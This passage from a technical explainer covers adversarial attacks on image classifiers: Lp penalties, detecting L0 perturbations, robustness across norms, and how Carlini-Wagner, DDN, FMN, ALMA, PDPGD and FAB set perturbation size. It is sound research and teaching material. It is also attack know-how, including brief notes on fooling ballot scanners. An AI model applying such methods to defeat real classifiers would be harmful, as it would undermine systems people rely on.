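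The floor in the margin loss also matters more for L1 than for L2. On the way to B, each unit of change to pixel 1 adds 1 to the L1 penalty and lowers the loss term by 4c. If c is below 0.25, no change lowers the objective. If c is above 0.25 and there is no floor, every further change lowers the objective, so the attack continues until the pixel is black. Chan shows that, without pixel limits, this objective has no minimum. With the floor at κ = 0, the attack stops at 0.25. The floor matters less with a squared L2 penalty because each further unit of change adds more to the penalty than the last.

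### What the perturbations look like

In an image, an L0 perturbation appears as a few strong specks. An L2 perturbation is a faint, uneven change, strongest where the classifier is most sensitive. An L-infinity perturbation is a faint change almost everywhere. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of 1/255, which is too small to see.

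*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) measures the spread of a perturbation by dividing the square of its L1 size by the square of its L2 size, which gives roughly the number of pixels that carry the change. For the perturbations towards B in the table, the result is 1 under L0 and L1, 3.2 under L2 and 4 under L-infinity.

L1 perturbations of real networks are less sparse than the linear case suggests, because pixel values reach their limits and gradients change during the attack. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked nine image models on four datasets with values of p from 1 to 2. Sparsity peaked at about p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1, partly because they had to use a different algorithm at exactly p = 1. For most models, that algorithm changed more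 pixels than the other one did at p = 1.01. On adversarially trained models, attacks with p near 1 had to change a large fraction of the image.

The strong specks aren't always necessary either. Shirian and colleagues kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97 per cent of the original success rate, while the median largest change fell by 80 per cent. In one case, a cap of only 2/255 raised the success rate from 97.4 to 98.3 per cent. A cap can only remove options, so the uncapped search must have missed successful perturbations within its budget. The cap has to apply during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack couldn't move the lost change elsewhere.

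### Detecting L0 examples

An L0 penalty does not increase when an attack changes an already altered pixel further, so the altered pixels tend to stand out. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, used this to build a detector. In one of their examples, a pixel's red, green and blue values went from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). Their program marks extremely low or high values, except in large connected regions and bright areas such as sky, and replaces the marked values using their surroundings. A neural network then compares the input image with the repaired one to classify the input as adversarial or not.

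On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 97.1 per cent of examples from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack and 99.7 per cent of those from JSMA, an earlier attack that changes a few pixels at a time. The repair alone restored the correct class for 87.3 per cent of the Carlini and Wagner examples and 96.1 per cent of the JSMA examples. A detector trained only on JSMA examples still caught 99.4 per cent of Carlini and Wagner's, which suggests it had learned something common to L0 attacks rather than specific to JSMA.

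A newer detector, *USAD* (2026), caught essentially all attacks that changed between 10 and 100 pixels, and nearly all L1 attacks. But it was designed mainly for L2 and L-infinity attacks, so its success doesn't show that sparse perturbations are especially easy to detect. Zuo and colleagues' method is better evidence of a weakness specific to L0, because it relies on the isolated, extreme pixels that L0 attacks produce.

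### Why sizes in different norms don't compare

The sizes of one perturbation in different norms are related only loosely. For an image with d values, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the standard limits:

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞ and ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_2.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels each, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. A perturbation's L2 norm can therefore be anywhere from 1 to about 55 times its L-infinity norm.

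The usual test budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 under L1, 0.5 under L2 and 8/255 under L-infinity. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, which is 16 times the L-infinity budget. Neither budget is stricter than the other, so comparing 0.5 with 8/255 doesn't show which attack is larger.

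One alternative is to match attacks by their effect. Duhme and colleagues chose the budget for each norm, model and dataset so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value, then compared the perturbations. This is a fair way to compare the perturbations' shapes, but it can't show which norm a model is most robust to, because the procedure makes all the attacks equally successful.

L0 is also ambiguous for colour images, because it can count pixels or individual channels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels changes, and consider it not meaningful to let an attacker change one channel but not another. Other attacks count each channel separately. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a random-search attack that can do either, treats them as two threat models that are "not directly comparable". A change to k channels touches at most k pixels, while a change to k pixels may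 touch 3k channels, so anyone reporting an L0 result needs to give the unit. The usual test for sparse attacks now counts pixels. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), it allows changes to at most k pixels, each of which may take any value.

The other norms usually treat each channel as a separate value. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is a change of 3 under L1, 1.73 under L2 and 1 under L-infinity.

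### Reasons for choosing each norm

Someone testing a defence should start with the norm in which its designers claim robustness. Carlini and Wagner built L0 and L-infinity attacks partly because the designers of defensive distillation had argued that it was secure under those two norms. A failure under L2 wouldn't have contradicted that claim.

If the concern is a real attacker, the norm should reflect what that attacker can change. L0 suits dead pixels or large changes to a small part of an object, as *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out. L-infinity suits an attacker who can alter the whole image but must keep every change small. L2 and L1 limit the total change and correspond less obviously to any physical restriction. They are attractive partly because L2 has smooth gradients away from zero and L1 favours sparse changes without the difficult search that L0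 requires.

Printing and scanning an image can also change which norm works best. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank voting bubbles so that a classifier reads them as filled. They printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images, made with six kinds of attack against four models. L2 and L-infinity attacks were the most effective on the digital images, but after printing and scanning, L1 or L2 attacks were the most effective, depending on the model. A digital test under L-infinity alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the risk from printed ballots.

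Testing a model under the norm it was trained against shows whether the training worked, but the quickest way to find a weakness is often to test it under a different norm.

### Whether robustness carries over

In the broadest recent study, Scionis and colleagues ran ensembles of minimum-norm attacks on 30 defended models under all four norms. They ranked the defences by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. The table gives the ranks of six of their 20 CIFAR-10 models, with robust accuracy at the usual budgets in brackets, except for L0, which has no usual budget in their study.

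| Model | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 (0.3%) | 18 (7.4%) | 18 (0.0%) |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 (51.7%) | 3 (62.2%) | 16 (35.7%) |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 (43.6%) | 1 (77.1%) | 12 (44.0%) |
| C10 | L-infinity | 19 | 16 (4.4%) | 13 (65.3%) | 9 (57.4%) |
| C6 | L-infinity | 13 | 14 (7.8%) | 16 (62.7%) | 1 (66.7%) |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 | 3 (40.3%) | 7 (58.9%) | 15 (36.0%) |

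C6 is the best of the 20 models under L-infinity but keeps only 7.8 per cent accuracy under L1. C16 is the best under L0 but performs very poorly under the other norms. The models trained against L1 and L2 do better overall, though both rank much lower under L-infinity.

These models differ in more than their training norm, so the most informative comparison is between C10 and C11, which come from the same team and both use ResNet-18. The L2-trained model is 39 points better than the L-infinity-trained one under L1 and 12 points better under L2, but 13 points worse under L-infinity.

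Some robustness carries over. The inequalities guarantee only that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 covers every L2 perturbation up to a size of 0.031, but C6 keeps 62.7 per cent accuracy at an L2 size of 0.5, about 16 times larger. However, an L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker push a dozen values from one end of the scale to the other, and training against small changes gives little protection against that.

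The ImageNet results are different. All ten models were trained against L-infinity, and three from one team ranked in the top four under every norm. One of them kept 51.3 per cent accuracy under L-infinity, 31.3 per cent under L2 and 40.7 per cent under L1. Another team's model fell from 29.7 per cent under L-infinity to 1.0 per cent under L2 and 1.9 per cent under L1. Robustness clearly depends on more than the training norm, but the study doesn't isolate the other factors.

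The obvious remedy is to train against several norms at once. *Generalist++* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as averaging over norms or picking one at random for each step. Success is usually measured by union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attacks in all the norms. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. For C9 that limit is 36.0 per cent, which is lower than its accuracy under L1 or L2 alone.

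### The objection from human perception

Researchers often justify small norms by saying that people can't see the change. Others object that no Lp norm measures what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of the mismatch in both directions. Rotating or shifting an image slightly is almost invisible but produces a large distance in any of these norms, because nearly every pixel takes a new value. Removing a few important edges produces a small distance but an obvious difference.

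*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested whether pixel p-norms match how people perceive changes to an image. Participants saw an image change gradually in some direction and marked the point at which they could just notice a difference. If people judged changes by the L2 norm, for example, that point would come at the same L2 size in every direction. The L2 size at that point instead varied with direction, and so did the L0, L1 and L-infinity sizes.

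Attacks with the same norm limit can also differ greatly in visibility. In a small study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images from four attacks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84 per cent of one attack's images and about 30 per cent of another's. Every image was adversarial and the participants had to pick half of them, so these figures show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people would detect them.

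The most convincing reply is to keep the norm and drop the claim about perception. A small Lp budget defines a set of changes that shouldn't affect the correct label, so a classifier is wrong if one of them changes its answer from correct to incorrect, whether or not anyone can see the change. Some recent work takes this position, including *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, which calls its larger perturbations bounded worst cases and does not claim they are imperceptible.

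This reply works only if the budget is small enough that no allowed change alters what the image shows. A few dozen strong pixels could plausibly turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a classifier that changed its answer would then be right. The reply also leaves out rotations and colour shifts, which an attacker might prefer. The makers of the phishing pages mentioned earlier used cropping and blurring, which no small Lp budget covers.

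Another response is to measure perceptual distance as well. LPIPS compares two images through the internal features of a neural network, with 0 meaning identical, and SSIM compares their local structure, with 1 meaning identical. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used both on perturbations of up to 8/255. The mean LPIPS was 0.067, between 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. This comparison conveys the size of the change better than "8/255" does. However, LPIPS isn't a measurement of human vision, and an attack that minimised it could exploit errors in the network that computes it.

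Given this objection, a norm alone can't establish that a perturbation is invisible. The distances are still useful for comparing attacks or defences under the same norm, which is what most evaluations use them for.

### Penalties outside the Lp family

The margin loss works with any penalty that an optimiser can handle, and some data, such as event camera recordings, need a different one. An event camera records an event each time a pixel's brightness changes, rather than taking pictures at fixed intervals. Each event contains the pixel's position, the time and whether the pixel became brighter or darker. A recording is therefore a set of points in space and time.

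Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, attack classifiers of such recordings by moving events slightly in position and time. Their loss is the non-targeted margin loss of the previous section, written in the equivalent form max(gap + κ, 0). Their penalty is

(1/N) · sum over i of ( min over j of ‖x′_i − x_j‖_2 ),

where x_j are the N original events and x′_i the altered ones. For each altered event, the formula finds the nearest original event and takes the distance to it, then averages the results. The weight multiplies this penalty instead of the loss, as in Szegedy's version.

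The penalty compares two sets of points and ignores which event moved where. Suppose a recording has two events at the same pixel, at times 0 and 1. If they swap times, the L2 size of the perturbation is 1.41, but the penalty is 0. A zero penalty makes sense for a classifier that treats its input as an unordered set, provided the two events are otherwise identical.

The formula also measures distance in only one direction, from each altered event to the nearest original one, so it can miss the loss of an event. If both events move to time 0, each still coincides with an original event and the penalty is again 0, even though no event remains at time 1. Adding the average distance from each original event to the nearest altered one would penalize this change.

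The attack doesn't seem to have exploited this much. It succeeded on every recording in tests with three models and three datasets, and its L2 distances, which do track individual events, were smaller than those of an adapted Carlini and Wagner attack in all nine cases. On a gesture dataset with the PointNet++ model, the distance was 0.35 against 0.69. The smaller distances probably aren't due to the penalty, because the attack also spreads each change to neighbouring events. In a separate test on the gesture data, turning that off raised the L2 distance from 1.02 to 1.16.

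Ren and colleagues also measured distortion in time, as the average shift in an event's timestamp divided by the length of the recording. Their attack shifted timestamps less than the adapted one in eight of the nine cases and slightly more in the other, 0.0127 against 0.0124. A penalty that treats time like any other coordinate doesn't specifically protect the timing of events, so an attacker who needs to preserve it would have to add a separate term.

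## Setting the penalty weight, or replacing it

The penalty weight c sets how much the score gap counts relative to the size term in the objective. At c = 0.08, reducing the gap by one logit is worthwhile if it increases the size term by no more than 0.08. If c is too small, the attack stops while the classifier is still right, and if c is too large, the attack succeeds but often with a larger perturbation than necessary.

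### The example at different weights

In the example classifier, each unit of L2 length toward B reduces the score gap by 5 logits. With the squared L2 norm as the penalty, the attack stops at a length of 2.5c, where the gap is 1 − 12.5c, unless it reaches the floor of the margin loss first. The table shows where the attack ends.

| c | Squared L2, κ = 0 | Squared L2, κ = 0.5 | Unsquared L2, κ = 0 |
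|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | length 0.1, gap 0.5 | length 0.1, gap 0.5 | length 0, gap 1.0 |
| 0.08 | length 0.2, gap 0 | length 0.2, gap 0 | length 0, gap 1.0 |
| 0.10 | length 0.2, gap 0 | length 0.25, gap −0.25 | length 0, gap 1.0 |
| 0.12 | length 0.2, gap 0 | length 0.3, gap −0.5 | length 0, gap 1.0 |
| 0.30 | length 0.2, gap 0 | length 0.3, gap −0.5 | length 0.2, gap 0 |

At c = 0.04 the attack fails, stopping with half of the gap left. From c = 0.08 upwards it ends exactly on the boundary. With κ = 0.5 it needs c = 0.12 to reach the full margin. At c = 0.10 the classifier is wrong, but B leads by only 0.25, so anyone searching for c with a positive κ has to decide whether a partial margin counts as a success.

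The unsquared norm has a threshold, as the L1 penalty did in the previous section. The attack doesn't move when c is below 0.2, and it goes all the way to the boundary when c is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, every point on the way to the boundary has the same objective. The size of the gap doesn't affect this threshold. If A led B by 3.0 instead of 1.0, the squared version would need c = 0.24 instead of 0.08, but the unsquared version would still need 0.2. In general, if g is the initial gap and v its gradient, the weight needed is 2(g + κ)/‖v‖² for the squared norm and 1/‖v‖ for the unsquared one.

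Carlini and Wagner argue, as described earlier, that the attack cannot move at all unless c exceeds 1 divided by the slope of the loss. This is true for the unsquared norm, but their L2 attack squares the norm. The squared norm has zero slope at the original image, so any positive c gets the attack moving, although it stops almost at once if the slope of the loss is very small.

### When the penalty is exact

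The threshold of 0.08 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, the rate at which the smallest squared length grows as the attacker demands a larger lead. Giving B a lead of κ requires a squared length of ((1 + κ)/5)², which grows by 0.08 per logit at κ = 0. If c is below that rate, covering the last stretch to the boundary adds more to the squared length than it takes off the margin loss weighted by c.

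For a convex problem, such as a linear classifier with two classes, minimising the penalised objective gives the smallest successful perturbation δ* whenever c is at least the multiplier λ. Because the problem is convex, ‖δ‖² + λ · gap is at least ‖δ*‖² for every δ. Replacing λ · gap with c · max(gap, 0), where c ≥ λ, never lowers the sum, so the penalised objective is also at least ‖δ*‖². At δ* the penalty is zero and the objective equals ‖δ*‖², so no perturbation does better. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. Chan points out that the clipped objective is itself convex here, so a standard convex solver can find the answer.

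The penalty is exact because the margin loss has a corner at the boundary. If the attack squared the clipped gap to get a smooth loss, with weight ρ, it would stop in the example with a gap of 1/(1 + 25ρ), which is 0.038 at ρ = 1 and 0.0004 at ρ = 100. The slope of the squared gap approaches zero at the boundary, so no finite weight brings the attack to the boundary.

### Are the two problems equivalent?

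Carlini and Wagner say that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent, in the sense that for some c they have the same optimal solution. They don't prove this, and the proof above doesn't apply to a neural network because its score gap isn't convex.

The statement can fail. Suppose the gap is (0.2 − t)³ after an attack has moved a distance t. The boundary is at t = 0.2, but the gap flattens out just before it, so the attack stops short for every finite c. The statement holds only if the gap rises at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest success.

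Networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, meet this condition. Their score gap consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it can't flatten out gradually. A suitable c therefore exists whenever some valid image fools the network, if a tie counts as a success. Carlini and Wagner's claim holds for the ReLU networks they mainly worked with.

However, the claim concerns the best solution of the penalised problem, which gradient descent may not find. This happens in the example even though all its logits are linear. At c = 0.04, descent moves towards B, the best wrong class at the start, and stops with an objective of 0.03. Lowering pixel 4 by 0.12 instead makes C tie with A and gives an objective of 0.0144. So c = 0.04 is large enough for the penalised problem to have the right solution, but the attack still fails. Raising c makes the attack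 reach B at a distance of 0.2, but never C, which is only 0.12 away.

With several wrong classes, the score gap is the smallest of A's leads over them, and the smallest of several linear functions isn't convex. A real network's scores are also nonlinear. A sufficiently large c guarantees only that a boundary point closer to the original input than its neighbours on the boundary is a local minimum of the objective, and another part of the boundary may be closer still.

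### Searching for c

The right c depends on the gap and the slopes, so it differs from image to image. The usual solution is a binary search that keeps separate bounds for each image, even when the images are attacked in a batch.

1. Set the lower bound to 0, leave the upper bound open and choose a small c. Carlini's L2 script starts at 0.001, while Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, started at 0.01 when they ran the attack for comparison.
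2. Run the whole attack on the image with this c.
3. If it fooled the classifier, make c the new upper bound. If not, make c the new lower bound.
4. If there is an upper bound, try the midpoint next. If there is none yet, multiply c by 10.
5. After a fixed number of runs, return the smallest successful perturbation from any of them.

In the example, with the squared norm, κ = 0 and a start at 0.01, the first five runs go as follows.

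| Run | c | Outcome | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | fails, gap 0.875 | 0.01, none |
| 2 | 0.1 | succeeds at length 0.2 | 0.01, 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.055 | fails, gap 0.31 | 0.055, 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0775 | fails, gap 0.03 | 0.0775, 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.08875 | succeeds at length 0.2 | 0.0775, 0.08875 |

The search is converging on 0.08, but runs 3 to 5 don't improve the perturbation, because every c above the threshold gives the same one. If real attacks behaved like this, one large c would work for every image and the search would be unnecessary.

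Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Below 0.1 it rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were further from the originals. They therefore recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting distance was within 5 per cent of the distance at the best value of c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent. The distance at the best c may still be larger than the true minimum.

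No single value of c would have worked for all images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best c that a nine-step search found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2^−11 (about 0.0005) to 2^5 (32). Adversarially trained models often needed higher values. The formula for the squared norm suggests a reason. If training flattens the slopes of the gap, ‖v‖² becomes smaller and the required c becomes larger.

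The search takes a lot of computation because every value of c needs a full run. Nine runs of 10,000 iterations come to 90,000 iterations for one image.

### Why a large c makes descent greedy

For an exact penalty, raising c above the threshold doesn't change the best solution, so the growing distances in Carlini and Wagner's sweep must come from how gradient descent searches for it. They attribute the growth to greedy first steps, which a large c causes by making the loss outweigh the distance, as happened with the losses based on probabilities.

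In the example, when the perturbation has length 0.1, the size term pulls back towards the original image with a gradient of length 0.2, while the loss term pushes forward with a gradient of length 5c. At c = 0.08 the loss gradient has length 0.4, so the size term substantially affects the direction. At c = 100 the loss gradient has length 500, and the size term has almost no effect. This does no harm in a linear classifier, where the steepest direction leads straight to the nearest point of B's boundary. In a network the steepest direction changes along the way, so an attack that follows it without any pull from the size term may cross the boundary far from the closest point.

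Once the attack has crossed the decision boundary, the norm penalty pulls the image back to it, usually near the crossing point. The attack can then move along the boundary, but only to the nearest local minimum.

Adam probably makes the problem worse, because it divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. At c = 100 in the example, the slope for pixel 1 is 400 before the perturbation crosses the boundary and about 0.3 afterward, when only the size term is left. The perturbation hardly shrinks until the large values have decayed from the average.

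### Adjusting the allowed size: DDN and FMN

An attack can avoid the exchange rate altogether by fixing the size of the perturbation at each step and changing that size according to whether the attack is succeeding. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), does this for L2. It starts with an allowed length ε of 1 and repeats these steps:

- take a step of fixed length in the direction that raises the cross-entropy of the true class;
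- multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image fools the classifier, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't;
- rescale the perturbation to length ε, then clip the pixels to [0,1].

At the end it returns the closest success. The gradient decides only the direction, so nothing has to balance the loss against the distance.

Suppose the direction has settled toward B, where the boundary is at 0.2, with γ = 0.05 and ε now at 0.21. The attack succeeds, so ε falls to 0.1995. The next attack fails, so ε rises to 0.2095, slightly below the original 0.21. Each pair of steps multiplies ε by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975. After 19 pairs, the closest success is at 0.2002.

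DDN adjusts the size of the perturbation at every iteration, whereas a search over c adjusts c only after a full run of the attack. Rony and colleagues report results comparable to Carlini and Wagner's with about a hundredth of the iterations. On ImageNet, DDN attacked 1,000 images in under 10 minutes, while the Carlini and Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

One weakness of DDN is its cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. Scaling each gradient to length 1, as DDN does, corrects for a small gradient but not for a zero one. DDN also stretches any perturbation shorter than ε to length ε, which works badly for norms that favour sparse changes.

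*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the FMN attack, which works for the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. FMN follows the gradient of the score gap instead of cross-entropy, and it shrinks perturbations larger than ε but never stretches smaller ones. Its rule for setting ε has three cases.

Before the first success, FMN estimates the distance to the boundary with the dual-norm formula from the previous section:

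ε = ‖δ‖_p + gap / ‖gradient of the gap‖_q.

At the example's starting point, this gives 0.2 under L2 and 0.111 under L-infinity, the exact distances to B. If the current image fails after an earlier success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 + γ. If the current image succeeds, FMN sets ε to the smaller of (1 − γ)ε and the norm of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Over the run, γ shrinks from a starting value such as 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001, which damps the swings across the boundary.

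To measure speed, Pintor and colleagues counted the forward passes each L2 attack needed to come within 10 per cent of the result it reached after 1,000 passes. On an undefended MNIST network, FMN needed 16 passes and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 110. On a network trained against L2 attacks, FMN again needed 16, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 335.

FMN also needs less tuning. When Pintor and colleagues switched from the best settings for each image to a single setting for the whole dataset, the median distance on the L2-trained network rose from 2.78 to 3.71 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only from 2.50 to 2.61 for FMN. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, they tuned the step size and the starting value of c, so a nine-step search evidently doesn't make up for a poor starting value.

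FMN can have trouble at the beginning if the gradients around the original image are flat or noisy, which Pintor and colleagues suspect is the case for some robust models. The attack can then start from a point near the boundary, found by a ten-step binary search along the line between the original image and an image of another class. Later versions keep the rule for ε and improve the rest. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) tunes the optimiser, the loss and the step-size schedule, but not the rule for ε, because that rule adjusts only one number. *HO-FMN* (2024) starts ε at infinity so that the first steps can explore without a limit on the perturbation's norm.

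### Updating the weight during the run: ALMA and PDPGD

Another approach keeps a weight on the loss but adjusts it as the attack proceeds. Its basis is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard tool of constrained optimisation. The method combines a multiplier μ, which is an estimate of the right weight, with a smooth penalty of strength ρ. After each round of minimisation, the textbook rule is

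new μ = max(μ + ρ · gap, 0).

The multiplier μ rises when the gap is positive, which means the weight was too low, and falls when the gap is negative. In the example, starting from μ = 0 with ρ = 0.08, μ goes to 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.075. Each update halves its distance from the correct value of 0.08, and the gap also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. The smooth penalty alone would need an infinite weight to close the gap, but with the multiplier a moderate ρ is enough.

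Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, found the textbook method too slow for this purpose, because it finishes a minimisation before each update. Their attack, ALMA, updates μ and the perturbation together on every iteration. It measures progress by h, which is the scale-free DLR loss with its sign reversed. It then computes

μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2 if h is zero or more, and μ/(1 − ρh)² if h is negative.

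In the example, h starts at 0.83. With μ and ρ both at their initial value of 1, the formula gives 3.01. If the attack had already succeeded with h = −0.5, the formula would give 0.44.

Using these values directly makes μ fluctuate, so ALMA averages them. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the new μ is nine-tenths of the old one plus a tenth of the computed value, which gives 1.20 at the start of the example. On one MNIST image, this averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2 every ten iterations if it has found no adversarial example and h has not fallen by at least 5 per cent.

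A full ALMA run takes 100 or 1,000 forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Carlini and Wagner's attack, run with nine values of c and up to 1,000 iterations for each, averaged nearly 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes on CIFAR-10 and found perturbations of about the same size. ALMA can minimise any distance that has a usable gradient because, unlike DDN and FMN, it doesn't need to project onto a ball of a given size. Rony, Granger and colleagues also used it to minimise LPIPS and a standard measure of colour difference.

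PDPGD, the attack that Matyasko and Chau proposed, treats the choice of weight as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to minimise a weighted sum of its size and a loss. The other sets the weights. While the classifier is still right, the second player raises the weight on the loss, and once the classifier is wrong, it lowers it. The updates are multiplicative, which keeps the weights positive, and the two weights always add up to 1. (The printed formula for this update raises the weight after a success, which is the wrong way round, so an implementer should follow the description in words.)

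The loss, log(1 + e^gap), is smooth and never reaches a minimum, so after a success only the falling weight stops the perturbation from growing. The attack therefore hovers around the boundary and has to save the smallest successful perturbation found so far.

PDPGD can also handle norms that have corners or no useful gradient. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then applies a proximal step, which shrinks the perturbation in a way that suits the norm. For example, with a shrinkage of 0.1, the proximal step turns the perturbation (−0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) into (−0.2, 0, −0.3, 0) for the L1 norm and (−0.24, 0, −0.32, 0) for the L2 norm.

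| Norm | Effect of the proximal step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | moves every change 0.1 closer to zero | (−0.2, 0, −0.3, 0) |
| L2 | shortens the whole perturbation by 0.1 | (−0.24, 0, −0.32, 0) |
| L-infinity | trims the largest changes | (−0.3, 0, −0.3, 0) |

Under L1, any change smaller than 0.1 would become exactly zero, which makes the perturbations sparse. For convex problems, the error after T proximal steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary descent on a function with corners.

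Matyasko and Chau ran PDPGD for 500 iterations from each starting point, then 500 more to refine the best result. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with nine values of c, using 10,000 iterations for each value. PDPGD saves iterations because it never restarts for a new weight, but they still tuned its learning rate for the perturbation.

### Projecting onto the boundary: FAB

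The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack has neither a penalty weight nor a step size. Croce and Hein (2020) presented it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Like DeepFool, it treats the classifier as linear around the current image and calculates where the boundary would then be. Each iteration has four parts.

First, FAB picks the nearest wrong class as DeepFool does, with the dual-norm formula. Next, it finds the closest point on that class's estimated boundary twice, once from the current image and once from the original, allowing only valid pixel values. It then moves to a weighted average of the two points:

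next image = (1 − a)(current image + η · d) + a(original image + η · d₀).

Here d and d₀ are the moves that would take the current and the original image to the estimated boundary. The weight a is ‖d‖/(‖d‖ + ‖d₀‖), capped at 0.1 in most of the experiments. The factor η, usually 1.05, makes the attack overshoot slightly so that it crosses the boundary, and a final clip keeps the pixels valid. If the new image fools the classifier, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

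Unlike FAB, DeepFool doesn't pull its iterates towards the original image, and it stops at its first success, so it often ends up further from the original than necessary. After its last iteration, FAB also runs a three-step search along the line between its best result and the original.

In the example under L2, FAB therefore picks C straight away. It overshoots to 0.126, and the final search brings it back to 0.12, whereas the penalised attack ended at 0.2.

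Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the difference between two logits and its gradient by the same factor, so FAB takes the same path at any scale. Croce and Hein tested this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Projected gradient descent with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2 per cent. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9 per cent, or to 2.5 per cent with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3 per cent without rescaling or tuning.

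However, FAB needs extra gradients, one for every class at each iteration. Rony, Granger and colleagues counted 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes for 100 iterations on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For ImageNet, which has a thousand, Croce and Hein suggest a version that targets one likely wrong class at a time and accepts any misclassification it finds along the way.

### Adding rules about valid inputs

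Images only have to stay within the pixel limits, but other data has more rules. In a loan application, the debt-to-income ratio has to match the debt and the income. A simple check would reject an adversarial input that breaks such a rule.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, extend the augmented Lagrangian method to cover such rules. They write each rule as g_j(x) ≤ b_j and give it a multiplier λ_j and a penalty strength ρ_j of its own. Misclassification gets another pair. On each iteration, the multipliers follow the textbook rule:

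new λ_j = max(λ_j + ρ_j · (g_j(x + δ) − b_j), 0).

At regular intervals the attack also raises ρ_j for every rule that the input still breaks, up to a cap such as 10,000. Searching for fixed weights would be impractical, because with five rules plus misclassification, trying every combination of ten values per weight would take a million runs.

They tested the method on loan, network-traffic and industrial sensor data, with an L2 budget of 0.4. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier and satisfied the rules. On the loan data, their attack on individual inputs succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time after 300 iterations. MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that also takes the rules into account, succeeded 19.4 per cent of the time, and projected gradient descent, which ignores them, never succeeded. With more iterations and a population ten times as large, MoEvA2 beat their attack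 on the loan data, by 69.4 per cent to 56.6, but each of MoEvA2's steps took about six times as long. On the other four datasets, the two attacks' success rates with these larger settings were within about a percentage point of each other.

The rules have to be differentiable for the attack to follow their gradients. A requirement that a field contain a whole number, for example, would need a smooth approximation.

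## Running the L2 attack step by step

The attack is a short program with two loops. The inner loop runs gradient descent on the image for one value of the penalty weight c, and the outer loop chooses the next c. The steps below follow Carlini's script, *l2_attack.py* (2016), in its non-targeted mode, with the pixels rescaled to [0,1]. The rounding in step 9 comes from the paper and is not in the script.

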